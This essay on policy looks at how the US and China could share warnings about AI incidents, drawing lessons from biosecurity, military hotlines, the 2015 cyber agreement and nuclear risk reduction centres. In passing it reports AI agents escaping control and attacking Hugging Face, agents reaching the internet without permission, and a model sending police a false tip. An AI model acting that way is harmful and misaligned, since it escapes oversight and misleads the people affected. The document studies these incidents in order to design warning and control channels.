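Nobody verifies what the declarations contain. The Soviet Union filed its first ones in the late 1980s while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) that the convention still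 has no means of verification.

Unverified declarations have some value because they give other governments a list of places to ask about, and a false entry can embarrass a country later. But they have not settled suspicions between Washington and Beijing. American officials have long complained that China's declarations leave out a past weapons programme, which China denies having had. Chinese officials demand explanations of American laboratories abroad. A yearly count of AI incidents would have the same weakness, since the other government could not inspect the companies' logs.

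Scientists made some progress where governments could not agree. In 2015 China proposed that the convention's members adopt a model code of conduct for biologists, and Pakistan joined the effort, but the members did not agree on one. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, then worked on the text with scientists from about 20 countries and published the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* in July 2021, when the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 was near its worst.

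Under the guidelines' ten principles, scientists should consider how others might misuse their work, weigh the risks before and during a project, and balance openness against danger when they publish. Institutions should train their staff and give them a way to raise concerns. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the text, but the convention's 2022 review conference did not.

Agreement was possible partly because the guidelines require so little of governments. They are voluntary, reveal nothing about any laboratory and do not oblige anyone to report an accident. American and Chinese AI researchers could probably write similar guidelines for testing dangerous models. These would help engineers on both sides recognise the same problems, but each government would still have to decide whether to tell the other about them.

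### Where the rules stand now

Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He had started the same process in July 2020, but President Biden reversed it before it was complete. The United States is therefore no longer a member of the organisation that most often acted as an intermediary between it and China in health crises.

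The direct link still exists in a reduced form. The CDC still lists a Beijing office that trains Chinese field epidemiologists and works with China CDC on influenza. The two agencies have held regular technical meetings by video since early in the pandemic. In one current project, Chinese provinces are learning to measure their response to outbreaks against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response.

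Most other countries have tried to strengthen the common rules. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations. At the same assembly, China promised the WHO $500 million over five years. The agreement is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits.

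Under the planned annex, countries would quickly share dangerous viruses and their genetic sequences. In return, participating drug companies would set aside for the WHO a fifth of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

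The remaining disputes are about basic matters. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September governments were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". If nearly 200 governments need this long to agree on such a definition, the United States and China should not expect to agree during a crisis on what counts as an AI incident.

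### Making an early warning worth sending

Local officials in Guangdong and Wuhan had more to lose from bad news than the country did, and AI companies are in a similar position. A Chinese lab that reports a runaway agent might fear American sanctions, and an American lab might fear lawsuits and lost customers. The two governments could promise never to impose new trade restrictions solely because of a prompt notice. South Africa's case suggests that such a promise may not hold, because governments imposed needless travel restrictions even though the International Health Regulations already discouraged them. Practical help is a more dependable reward. China's influenza laboratories received training and early data along with requests for samples, and a company that reports an escaped agent could likewise receive indicators from others that have seen the same behaviour.

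A first warning works best when it leaves out questions of cause and blame. In the early weeks of 2020, foreign health officials mainly needed to know how the virus spread and how to test for it. Its origin mattered for preventing the next pandemic, but the search for it soon became an argument about guilt, and each new request for data began to look like an accusation. An AI notice could describe what the agents are doing and how to stop them, and leave the question of which lab was careless to a later review.

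The 7-1-7 target also suggests a way to judge an AI channel before a crisis, by timing detection and notification separately. When an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip, the company took more than two months to find out, so a faster channel between Washington and Beijing would have saved almost no time. In Wuhan, by contrast, doctors had noticed something wrong in December, and the worst delays came when officials had to decide what to pass on.

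Finally, a channel can weaken long before anyone needs it. The health partnership ended gradually, as one memorandum lapsed, a few posts went unfilled and samples arrived late. Few people outside the two agencies noticed until the pandemic. Formal talks between the two governments have often stopped as quietly. Routine exchanges about fraud and ordinary cybercrime would give AI officials a reason to speak every week, so a missed week would alert them to a problem while they could still fix it.

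## How hotlines and the 2015 cyber agreement have worked

A hotline is a direct line of communication that two governments keep ready for emergencies. Besides equipment, which is easy to buy, it needs named officials at each end who have the authority to answer and enough practice to answer well. In September 2026 Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, told Lim and Kok that contact points, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents would help the US and Chinese governments establish the facts early in an AI crisis.

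Washington and Beijing have had hotlines since the 1990s. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) examines the hotlines in the table and finds that Beijing has rarely used them in a crisis.

| Line | Set up | Whom it connects | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' telephone link | 1998 | The two presidents | Not used in the 2001 aircraft collision |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008, with video from 2015 | Defence ministers and senior officers | Routine calls, a successful reassurance in 2020, a refused call in 2023 |
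| Cybercrime hotline | 2016 | Officials who deal with cybercrime | Little is public |

### Calls during a crisis

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had hit the wrong building. The hotline between the two countries' leaders was then about a year old. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang refused to take the call for several days and suspended contacts between the two militaries.

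On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans aboard the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island. Freeman and McFarland write that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer* says the silence lasted 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". The two figures may refer to different calls. US officials did not know what had happened to the crew during the most dangerous part of the crisis.

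The two militaries regularly use the Defense Telephone Link, but mostly for routine business. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, its crew acknowledged radio requests to return it and then ignored them. Neither military appears to have used the telephone link during the incident.

The clearest refusal came in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the link. Wei declined, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had understood that the link was meant for this kind of event.

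The link did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Trump might start a conflict before the November election, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to Track II dialogues, which had already conveyed Chinese worries to the Pentagon, so Milley knew which fear to address.

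Beijing took the call in 2020, when it feared an American attack, and refused it in 2023, when the danger had passed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* concludes from such cases that Beijing leaves calls unanswered deliberately, and that it does so when Chinese leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. This explanation fits both cases but is hard to test, because a call may also go unanswered while an official waits for instructions. An American commander would therefore be taking a serious risk by treating silence as reassurance.

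### The American complaint and the Chinese reply

American officials have complained about these silences under several presidents. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated President Biden's Asia policy, said the hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms". In 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he had been asking for more than two years to speak to his Chinese counterparts, according to Breaking Defense, a military news site. His successor, Samuel Paparo, finally held a call with the head of China's Southern Theater Command in September 2024.

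China replies that a hotline can encourage risky conduct. American ships and surveillance aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing would like them to leave. If a reliable hotline made a collision less dangerous, the Americans might come closer. When reports of Austin's earlier approaches emerged in 2021, the defence ministry spokesperson Tan Kefei said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

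This argument has some merit. People who are insured against a loss often take less care to avoid it, and Rear Admiral Mike Studeman, a former head of US naval intelligence, described the Chinese reasoning in nearly the same terms. But American forces kept operating near China throughout the years of unanswered calls, so leaving the calls unanswered has not had the effect Beijing wanted. American forces might have gone further if the hotline had worked better, but nobody can show whether they would have.

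Chinese experts also disagree with one another. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China deliberately refuses and delays calls to show resolve and pressure the other side. Two scholars at the military's National Defense University, Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, doubt that hotlines can resolve deeper conflicts or even guarantee a quick response to immediate ones. But Hu Bo of Peking University wants a new line between the regional commanders, and Liu Mei has called for one between the coast guards.

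The seat-belt argument, that having a hotline encourages governments to take more risks, is weaker for AI. Neither government would deliberately send runaway AI agents into the other's hospitals just because it could use a hotline to apologise. The closest comparable risk is that a government would break into a network on purpose, then use the hotline to pass the intrusion off as a company's accident.

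### Who may pick up

A Chinese official who wanted to answer a hotline call might lack the authority to do so. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a call goes through four stages: a notification, an agreement to talk, scheduling and the conversation itself. Each stage needs approval, and the protocol allows 48 hours for a response. Dong Jun, the defence minister in 2024, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, so he could not have decided much on a call. According to Pacific Forum, Chinese officers may speak to foreign militaries in a crisis only after civilian leaders have approved what they will say.

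The personal risk to officials makes this worse. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes a system in which people try to avoid blame and nobody wants to give superiors bad news. Freeman and McFarland note that a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of coming under its influence.

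The exception is China's border with India, where Chinese and Indian battalion and brigade commanders have at least six hotlines they can use immediately, without the 48-hour protocol. Soldiers have died fighting there, so both armies know how dangerous a slow answer could be. The hotlines cover one area and one kind of incident, which makes it easier for Beijing to let local commanders handle the calls. An AI channel limited to technical facts about incidents might qualify for similar treatment, but one that also handled accusations and policy would probably have to wait for the leadership each time.

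Written messages could remove some of the difficulty. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, used teleprinters instead of telephones so that each side could read carefully before replying. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, proposes a text line between Washington and Beijing with a way to acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A duty officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing the government to anything. Text also suits AI warnings because they may include lists of server addresses, which are impractical to read out over the telephone.

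### The maritime agreement of 1998

The two militaries have had more success with scheduled meetings. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* says the agreement was meant to give naval and air officers "a stable channel for consultations" about how their ships and aircraft behave near each other. The officers do not try to settle who owns which waters. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which runs the talks for the American side, says the talks are not designed to resolve disagreements between the two forces.

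Meetings under the agreement started slowly. A statement distributed by the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2002) describes the April 2002 meeting, held a year after the EP-3 collision, as the third annual one. The agreement had been in force for three years when the aircraft collided, but the embassy's calls still went unanswered.

The longest recent interruption ran from December 2021 to April 2024 and included China's suspension of several military dialogues in August 2022. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site on the South China Sea, reports that critics consider the agreement easy to suspend because it is not legally binding. Meetings have been regular since April 2024. The two sides met in November 2024, the same month Dong Jun declined to meet Austin. According to Reuters, they met in April and November 2025, during a year of trade disputes.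 They met again in Honolulu in May 2026, and the latest session was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) says the officers reviewed how both militaries had followed their 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and discussed topics for 2027.

It is hard to tell whether the talks prevent accidents. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 risky interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The maritime talks were suspended for most of those two years, which may have contributed to the increase, but the political quarrels that stopped the talks may also have encouraged the interceptions.

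Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, treat the agreement as a model for an AI dialogue. They argue that the US and China can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. The record since 2024 supports them on routine meetings, but it is poor evidence that such talks would work in an emergency, because officers who meet twice a year still need someone with authority to answer between meetings.

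The two militaries are also discussing that problem. Their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and considered adding channels and communicating faster, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Americans call the meeting annual, but Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) counts it as the fourth, and the first was in October 2020.

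Progress on the crisis-communication memorandum promised in September was slow in mid-November. A South China Morning Post report, relayed in Tserkovny's *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents* (2026, in Russian), attributed this to disagreements within the American administration.

### The promise of September 2015

The two governments' main agreement on hacking came out of a confrontation. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies, and China withdrew from a joint working group on cybersecurity. In April 2015 President Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers. By September, with Xi's state visit to Washington days away, newspapers were reporting that Obama might use this power against Chinese companies.

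On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it did not prohibit ordinary espionage. Under the agreement, a government could still steal fighter aircraft plans for its air force, but not a solar panel design to give to a manufacturer.

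The agreement also had three practical parts:

- Each government would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help about malicious cyber activity coming from its territory.
- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the American side, and China named an official of ministerial rank.
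- A hotline would let officials raise problems that came up while they were dealing with a request.

The hotline was therefore mainly for complaining about slow or unhelpful replies. This was sensible because it gave officials ordinary reasons to call. The ministers first met in December 2015 and met twice more in 2016, the year the hotline came into use.

### What FireEye counted

In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye published *Redline Drawn*, the best-known attempt to measure whether Chinese hacking had changed. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. FireEye's analysts counted each "network compromise" since early 2013, defined as a successful remote entry into a victim's network. They found 262, with 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

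The number of intrusions FireEye recorded fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The number of active groups fell from between 60 and 70 in 2013 to 13 in the nine months after the agreement.

FireEye's counts include only compromises that its investigators and its customers' security products detected, though it thought this gave a reasonable picture. Its monthly chart shows active compromises, so one long intrusion probably appears in several months. Victims also tend to discover break-ins late, so the figures for early 2016 were probably too low when FireEye published them. But late discovery alone can't explain a fall of over 90%. FireEye also had little commercial reason to report that a threat it sold protection against was shrinking.

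The harder question is why the intrusions fell. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters, in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But FireEye's decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before there was a promise to keep. The firm noticed a further drop before Xi's visit and suspected that someone had ordered it to avoid embarrassing him. It regarded the agreement as one point in a longer change and offered other causes:

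- Xi was reorganising the military, bringing its hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends.
- Public reports had exposed the hackers. In 2013 Mandiant, a firm that FireEye later bought, had traced years of corporate theft to a particular Chinese army unit.
- The American charges and the threat of sanctions had raised the price of being caught.

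A rival explanation is that the hackers became harder to detect. MIT Technology Review reports that the earlier groups had been careless and that some operators used the army's hacking infrastructure to check their own Facebook and Twitter accounts. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, thought China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. FireEye partly agreed, describing the remaining threat as smaller in volume but more focused. In April and May 2016, for example, three groups broke into four companies involved in making semiconductors, although FireEye saw no sign that they took any data.

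Both explanations are probably partly right. The timing suggests that exposure and the threat of punishment did more than the agreement's text, which may mainly have let both presidents settle the dispute before the visit.

According to the US, the improvement did not last. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the ministerial meetings with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, that October. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries in association with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 promise, which China denied.

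The wording made such disputes almost impossible to settle. A stolen navigation system can help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer, and FireEye admitted that it often could not tell which purpose a theft served. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, neither government trusts the other to judge "intent", and talks about AI will probably run into the same problem. Listing AI incidents by target, such as hospitals, would avoid the question of intent.

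### Routine messages between Washington and Moscow

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a very different kind of line, between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. A group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed the centres as a place to discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents, but they were given only the job of passing on notifications required by arms control agreements. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet negotiators insisted on keeping the centres' first tasks strictly nuclear.

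The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. It later began handling messages about chemical weapons, conventional forces in Europe and cyber incidents. The table shows its message traffic with all its partners in 2022. New START was the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| Subject | Messages received | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
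| Long-range nuclear weapons (New START) | 891 | 1,182 |
| Military forces and exercises in Europe (Vienna Document) | 1,561 | 36 |
| Limits on conventional forces in Europe | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical weapons | 77 | 122 |
| Missile and space launches (Hague Code of Conduct) | 66 | 114 |
| Underground nuclear explosions | 8 | 8 |
| Service and miscellaneous messages | 10 | 2 |

The New START messages alone averaged nearly six a day. Most were routine, such as notice that a missile had moved between sites. Staff at the American centre work around the clock, translating each message and sending it to the relevant agencies. American and Russian operators also test the line every two hours.

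Routine traffic keeps the line usable. Operators find faults within hours rather than during a crisis, and they know the formats and recognise a genuine message. Most importantly, the two governments have approved the routine notifications in advance, so an officer can send one without asking a minister. An unusual message then stands out, and its recipients already know whom to alert.

On 11 September 2001 a hijacked aircraft hit the Pentagon and cut its normal link to the Russian military, leaving only one line to Moscow, according to TIME. The United States was raising the alert level of its forces, which Moscow might have taken as preparation for an attack. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to tell the Russians about the alert and assure them that it was "not directed at Russia".

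In 1995, scientists in Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice did not go through the centres, and it never reached the officers who watched for missiles. They took the rocket for a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have delivered the warning, which is plausible because the centre sat inside the defence ministry. An AI warning could similarly reach a trade official but not the hospital that needs it.

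Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she has reason to think well of the centres. She and Zhukov concede there is little public evidence that the centres prevented a war. They also say the centres cannot stop a government that deliberately makes nuclear threats, as Russia has done during its war in Ukraine.

According to their figures, the American centre handled almost 12,900 messages under New START between 2017 and 2022, but only 26 about cybersecurity. Moving a missile triggers a notification whether or not anyone is worried, whereas officials have to decide whether a cyber incident deserves one. A voluntary AI channel limited to serious incidents could easily be used as rarely. Elmgren and Koh want their proposed channel kept "operationally warm" through regular non-emergency exchanges, and the 26 messages suggest that the two governments would have to schedule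 these exchanges.

China has some experience with routine notices. It has an agreement with Russia on giving notice of missile launches, and under treaties from 1996 and 1997 it exchanges military data with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours. In September 2024 it also told the United States before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to communications that its leaders do not constantly oversee. The American centre is not ready for a Chinese partner either. A 2020 version of the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* page lists six working languages, none of them Chinese.

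The line to Moscow remains in place, although much of the communication it was built to carry has ended. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notifications voluntarily until that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. On the same day, the two countries agreed to restore a separate high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

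The centres now mainly handle launch notices for long-range missiles under the 1988 agreement, along with service messages and tests. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) calls that agreement a model of how technical risk reduction can survive extreme political tension. But daily traffic must be far lighter than in 2022, since New START accounted for nearly all the messages between the two countries.

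## Choosing a form of exchange: the proposals compared

The incident channel announced in September 2026 could be a telephone number, a yearly conference or a permanent office. Researchers in both countries have proposed versions of each. Their designs draw on five forms: a standing dialogue between governments, an emergency line, direct exchange between companies, exchange through a third party such as an international body, and public disclosure with no private exchange.

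*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a checklist for comparing the proposals. Drawing on a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, it lists seven things a designer has to settle: the goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether near misses count, whether anyone enforces reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. Most proposals for a US-China exchange deal with the first three but contain little about what happens after a report.

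### A standing dialogue

The exception is the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue that Godek and Elmgren proposed in September 2026. They want a permanent mechanism with regular meetings and a narrow scope, modelled on the two militaries' maritime talks. It would have four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own AI governance.
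3. Set up procedures for notifying the other government of an incident.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

The functions depend on one another. If OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, shared definitions would have let Chinese officials determine whether an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin counted as an incident. The notification procedure would have given them a contact to ask. In the later review, American officials could have explained why OpenAI missed its early warnings, and both governments could have told their own labs what to watch for.

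A coordinating group led by representatives appointed by each government would run the dialogue. Godek and Elmgren compare this to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, yearly meetings between 2009 and 2016 at which special representatives of the two presidents brought together officials from many agencies. Subgroups would do the detailed work, with members including technical officials, people from industry, and military and civilian cybersecurity specialists. Godek and Elmgren propose introducing the structure in phases. They would leave physical military AI systems, such as autonomous ships, to existing defence channels, which the two militaries would adapt for the purpose.

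Appointed representatives would help on the American side, where, according to the Asia Society, no agency combines technical, diplomatic and political authority. CAISI knows most about testing models but cannot compel a company to do anything. The National Nuclear Security Administration has helped run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, but has no general remit over AI. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little experience in the field. A representative with the president's backing could call on all three.

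The mechanism's size is also its weakness, because every additional agency needs a counterpart and a military subgroup would be an obvious one for Beijing to suspend in a dispute. Civilian work might continue in separate subgroups, but only if the coordinating group kept meeting.

Elmgren and Clarissa Koh had already suggested which agencies could run a lighter, purely civilian channel. The State Department would lead on the American side because it already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI would supply the technical staff. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has close ties to senior leaders and could pass a notice to engineers without first sending it up the political hierarchy. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, since the foreign ministry lacks technical expertise.

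Neither pairing matches the current talks, which trade officials lead. CAISI also has no exact Chinese equivalent. The closest candidate the Asia Society identifies, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does not test models itself, though some of its member institutes do.

### How much to ask of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a much less demanding exchange. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly, alongside officials senior enough to match their counterparts. They would compare ways of finding and reducing a few dangers from AI, including cyberattacks, help with weapons, and faulty output that could damage critical infrastructure. The only obligation, if any, would be to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happened. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on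 China's open-source developers.

In May, MacCarthy and Schonander cited a Cold War precedent, in which American and Soviet experts exchanged data on missile systems and worked together on inspection techniques. The comparison supports technical contact between rivals but not MacCarthy and Schonander's case against negotiation, because the experts' work served negotiated arms control agreements.

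They take their general approach from Sheehan (2026), whose *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan would have the two countries share information about some emerging threats and good methods for detecting dangerous abilities, and would treat any binding agreement as a bonus. He thinks the Americans could also learn from China's system for registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

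*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two ways technical talks can leak information. Participants may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or may accidentally reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Sheehan's rule of thumb addresses the first risk. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure such percentages in advance, so somebody would have to judge each technique separately, and cautious officials would probably refuse many.

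Kyle Chan's proposal to Hass has three parts. The two countries would adopt common but nonbinding guidelines for releasing advanced models, including safeguards to prevent the models from helping with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. They would also share limited information on attempted misuse and open formal and informal emergency channels. In October 2026, Chan suggested an easier first step, "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials would discuss a few incidents, some of them already public, before negotiating what each government must disclose. They might learn little new at first, but they could practise asking and answering questions with almost no risk of a leak.

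The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has concentrated on loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presenting the institute's method for detecting early signs of it to Chinese experts in April 2026. The method borrows from intelligence agencies' work on warning indicators. Participants in a standing dialogue could use it to draw up a joint list of signs. The list might include agents reaching the internet without permission, which an OpenAI team saw weeks before the Hugging Face attack. After the September summit, the institute's Kelly, Mishra and Murphy urged the governments to start talking regularly before the first AI crisis.

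Xiao, of Tsinghua, proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and compare methods for evaluating models, classifying risks and reporting incidents. Researchers would also meet online or in third countries, where they could disagree openly without fearing for their future travel or their employers' reputations. The governments would go beyond exchange by exploring voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that they consider unacceptable.

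Other Americans want the talks to limit AI itself. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, imagines a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations and the theft of models. The Center for American Progress wants a joint statement from the two presidents and a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations to discuss slowing development.

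James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. An exchange of incident reports could supply some of that data, so even people who hope to go further have a reason to begin with the modest proposals.

A small poll gives another reason. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for their value and their chances of progress. Seven were former officials who had taken part in US-China talks, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues. Both groups mostly thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The other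 six were more hopeful about nearly everything. A sample of 13 people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, is weak evidence about the odds, but the officials' pessimism comes from experience of such talks.

### Are talks without commitments worth holding?

Critics in Washington say such talks reward Beijing without binding it. As Kimmel summarises their case, Chinese officials have an incentive to concede little, and drawn-out negotiations delay changes that Beijing dislikes. Both governments can also use the talks to look responsible while doing nothing. Agreed wording may also hide disagreement, since "secure and controllable" AI can mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreigners.

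Supporters reply that the talks give Washington insight into Chinese risks. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that Americans need to keep talking to learn about China's "successes and failures" in AI. Sheehan explains how this could work without trust. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously and test for it, but a technical conversation often makes it obvious whether those officials have thought hard about it, which helps Washington predict what China might do.

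The benefit is real but easy to overstate. Chu also spoke of exploiting China's vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. Sheehan concedes that a government can understand a risk and still do nothing about it.

Much depends on what Washington concedes to keep the talks going. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, which is the kind of concession critics fear. Sheehan would refuse it, and says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in trading safety promises for looser chip controls. So far Washington seems to have needed to concede little, since new American chip restrictions did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen in November.

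In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) responded to the criticism that diplomacy encourages accommodation to Beijing. It argued that the United States can also use a channel to give firm warnings about how it would respond to particular behaviour. CNAS accepts that China's record on the 2015 cyber agreement calls for vigilance. That record also shows the limits of commitments, because the two governments still disagree about whether China kept its promise.

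A warning about a ransomware gang is useful as soon as it arrives, even if the sender has promised nothing else. The critics' charge therefore applies less to exchanges of information that the recipient can check or use than to meetings that produce only statements of shared concern. As R. David Edelman told Brookings, "no one wants to have a conversation for its own sake". A reasonable test after a year would be whether each government knows whom to call and has explained at least one incident that the other did not already understand.

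### An emergency line

Emergency lines appeal to reformers because of their Cold War record. Washington and Moscow used their line dozens of times, and in 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises", according to War on the Rocks. Lawfare argues for a line for AI because prevention will sometimes fail, so governments also need ways to respond to incidents and contain them.

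Xiao would start with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and let them grow into a fuller crisis system. The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone" for urgent concerns, though it calls the history of such lines mixed. Chan's version could go furthest because the two governments would sometimes use it to coordinate their responses.

Elmgren and Koh argue that the existing hotlines would not work for AI because, besides the delays and unanswered calls, the operators lack the expertise to judge an AI incident and the governments have no shared definitions or procedures. Both governments would formally recognize the new channel, which would include provisions for renewal. Its three tiers would draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

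Kimmel raises the obvious objection that Beijing may not answer a call. Elmgren and Koh rely mainly on shared fear, arguing that if both governments think they need the channel, neither gains by using it as leverage in other disputes. They point out that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has warned of "technological loss of control".

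The Chinese government would have less reason to answer an alert about foreign AI agents if it felt safe behind its internet firewall. In TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, a person familiar with recent talks calls Chinese leaders "overly confident" that the firewall protects them, though this source is anonymous and may have misjudged the leaders. Technical briefings on how agents spread could make an answer more likely, so even an emergency line needs some kind of dialogue to support it.

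### Exchange between companies

Under the American idea that labs should "police themselves", the companies themselves would share the information. One anonymous source described the idea to Reuters in early September 2026, in the article that The Jerusalem Post carried. That month's published agreements do not mention it. The article did not specify how often the labs would share information or what they would have to do after receiving a warning.

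Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial back channel between the countries, wants a more ambitious joint framework for monitoring AI agents in real time, according to TNW. The proposal is his own, not the administration's. A shared live feed would give the fastest warning, but it could also show each country what the other's companies and agencies use their agents for.

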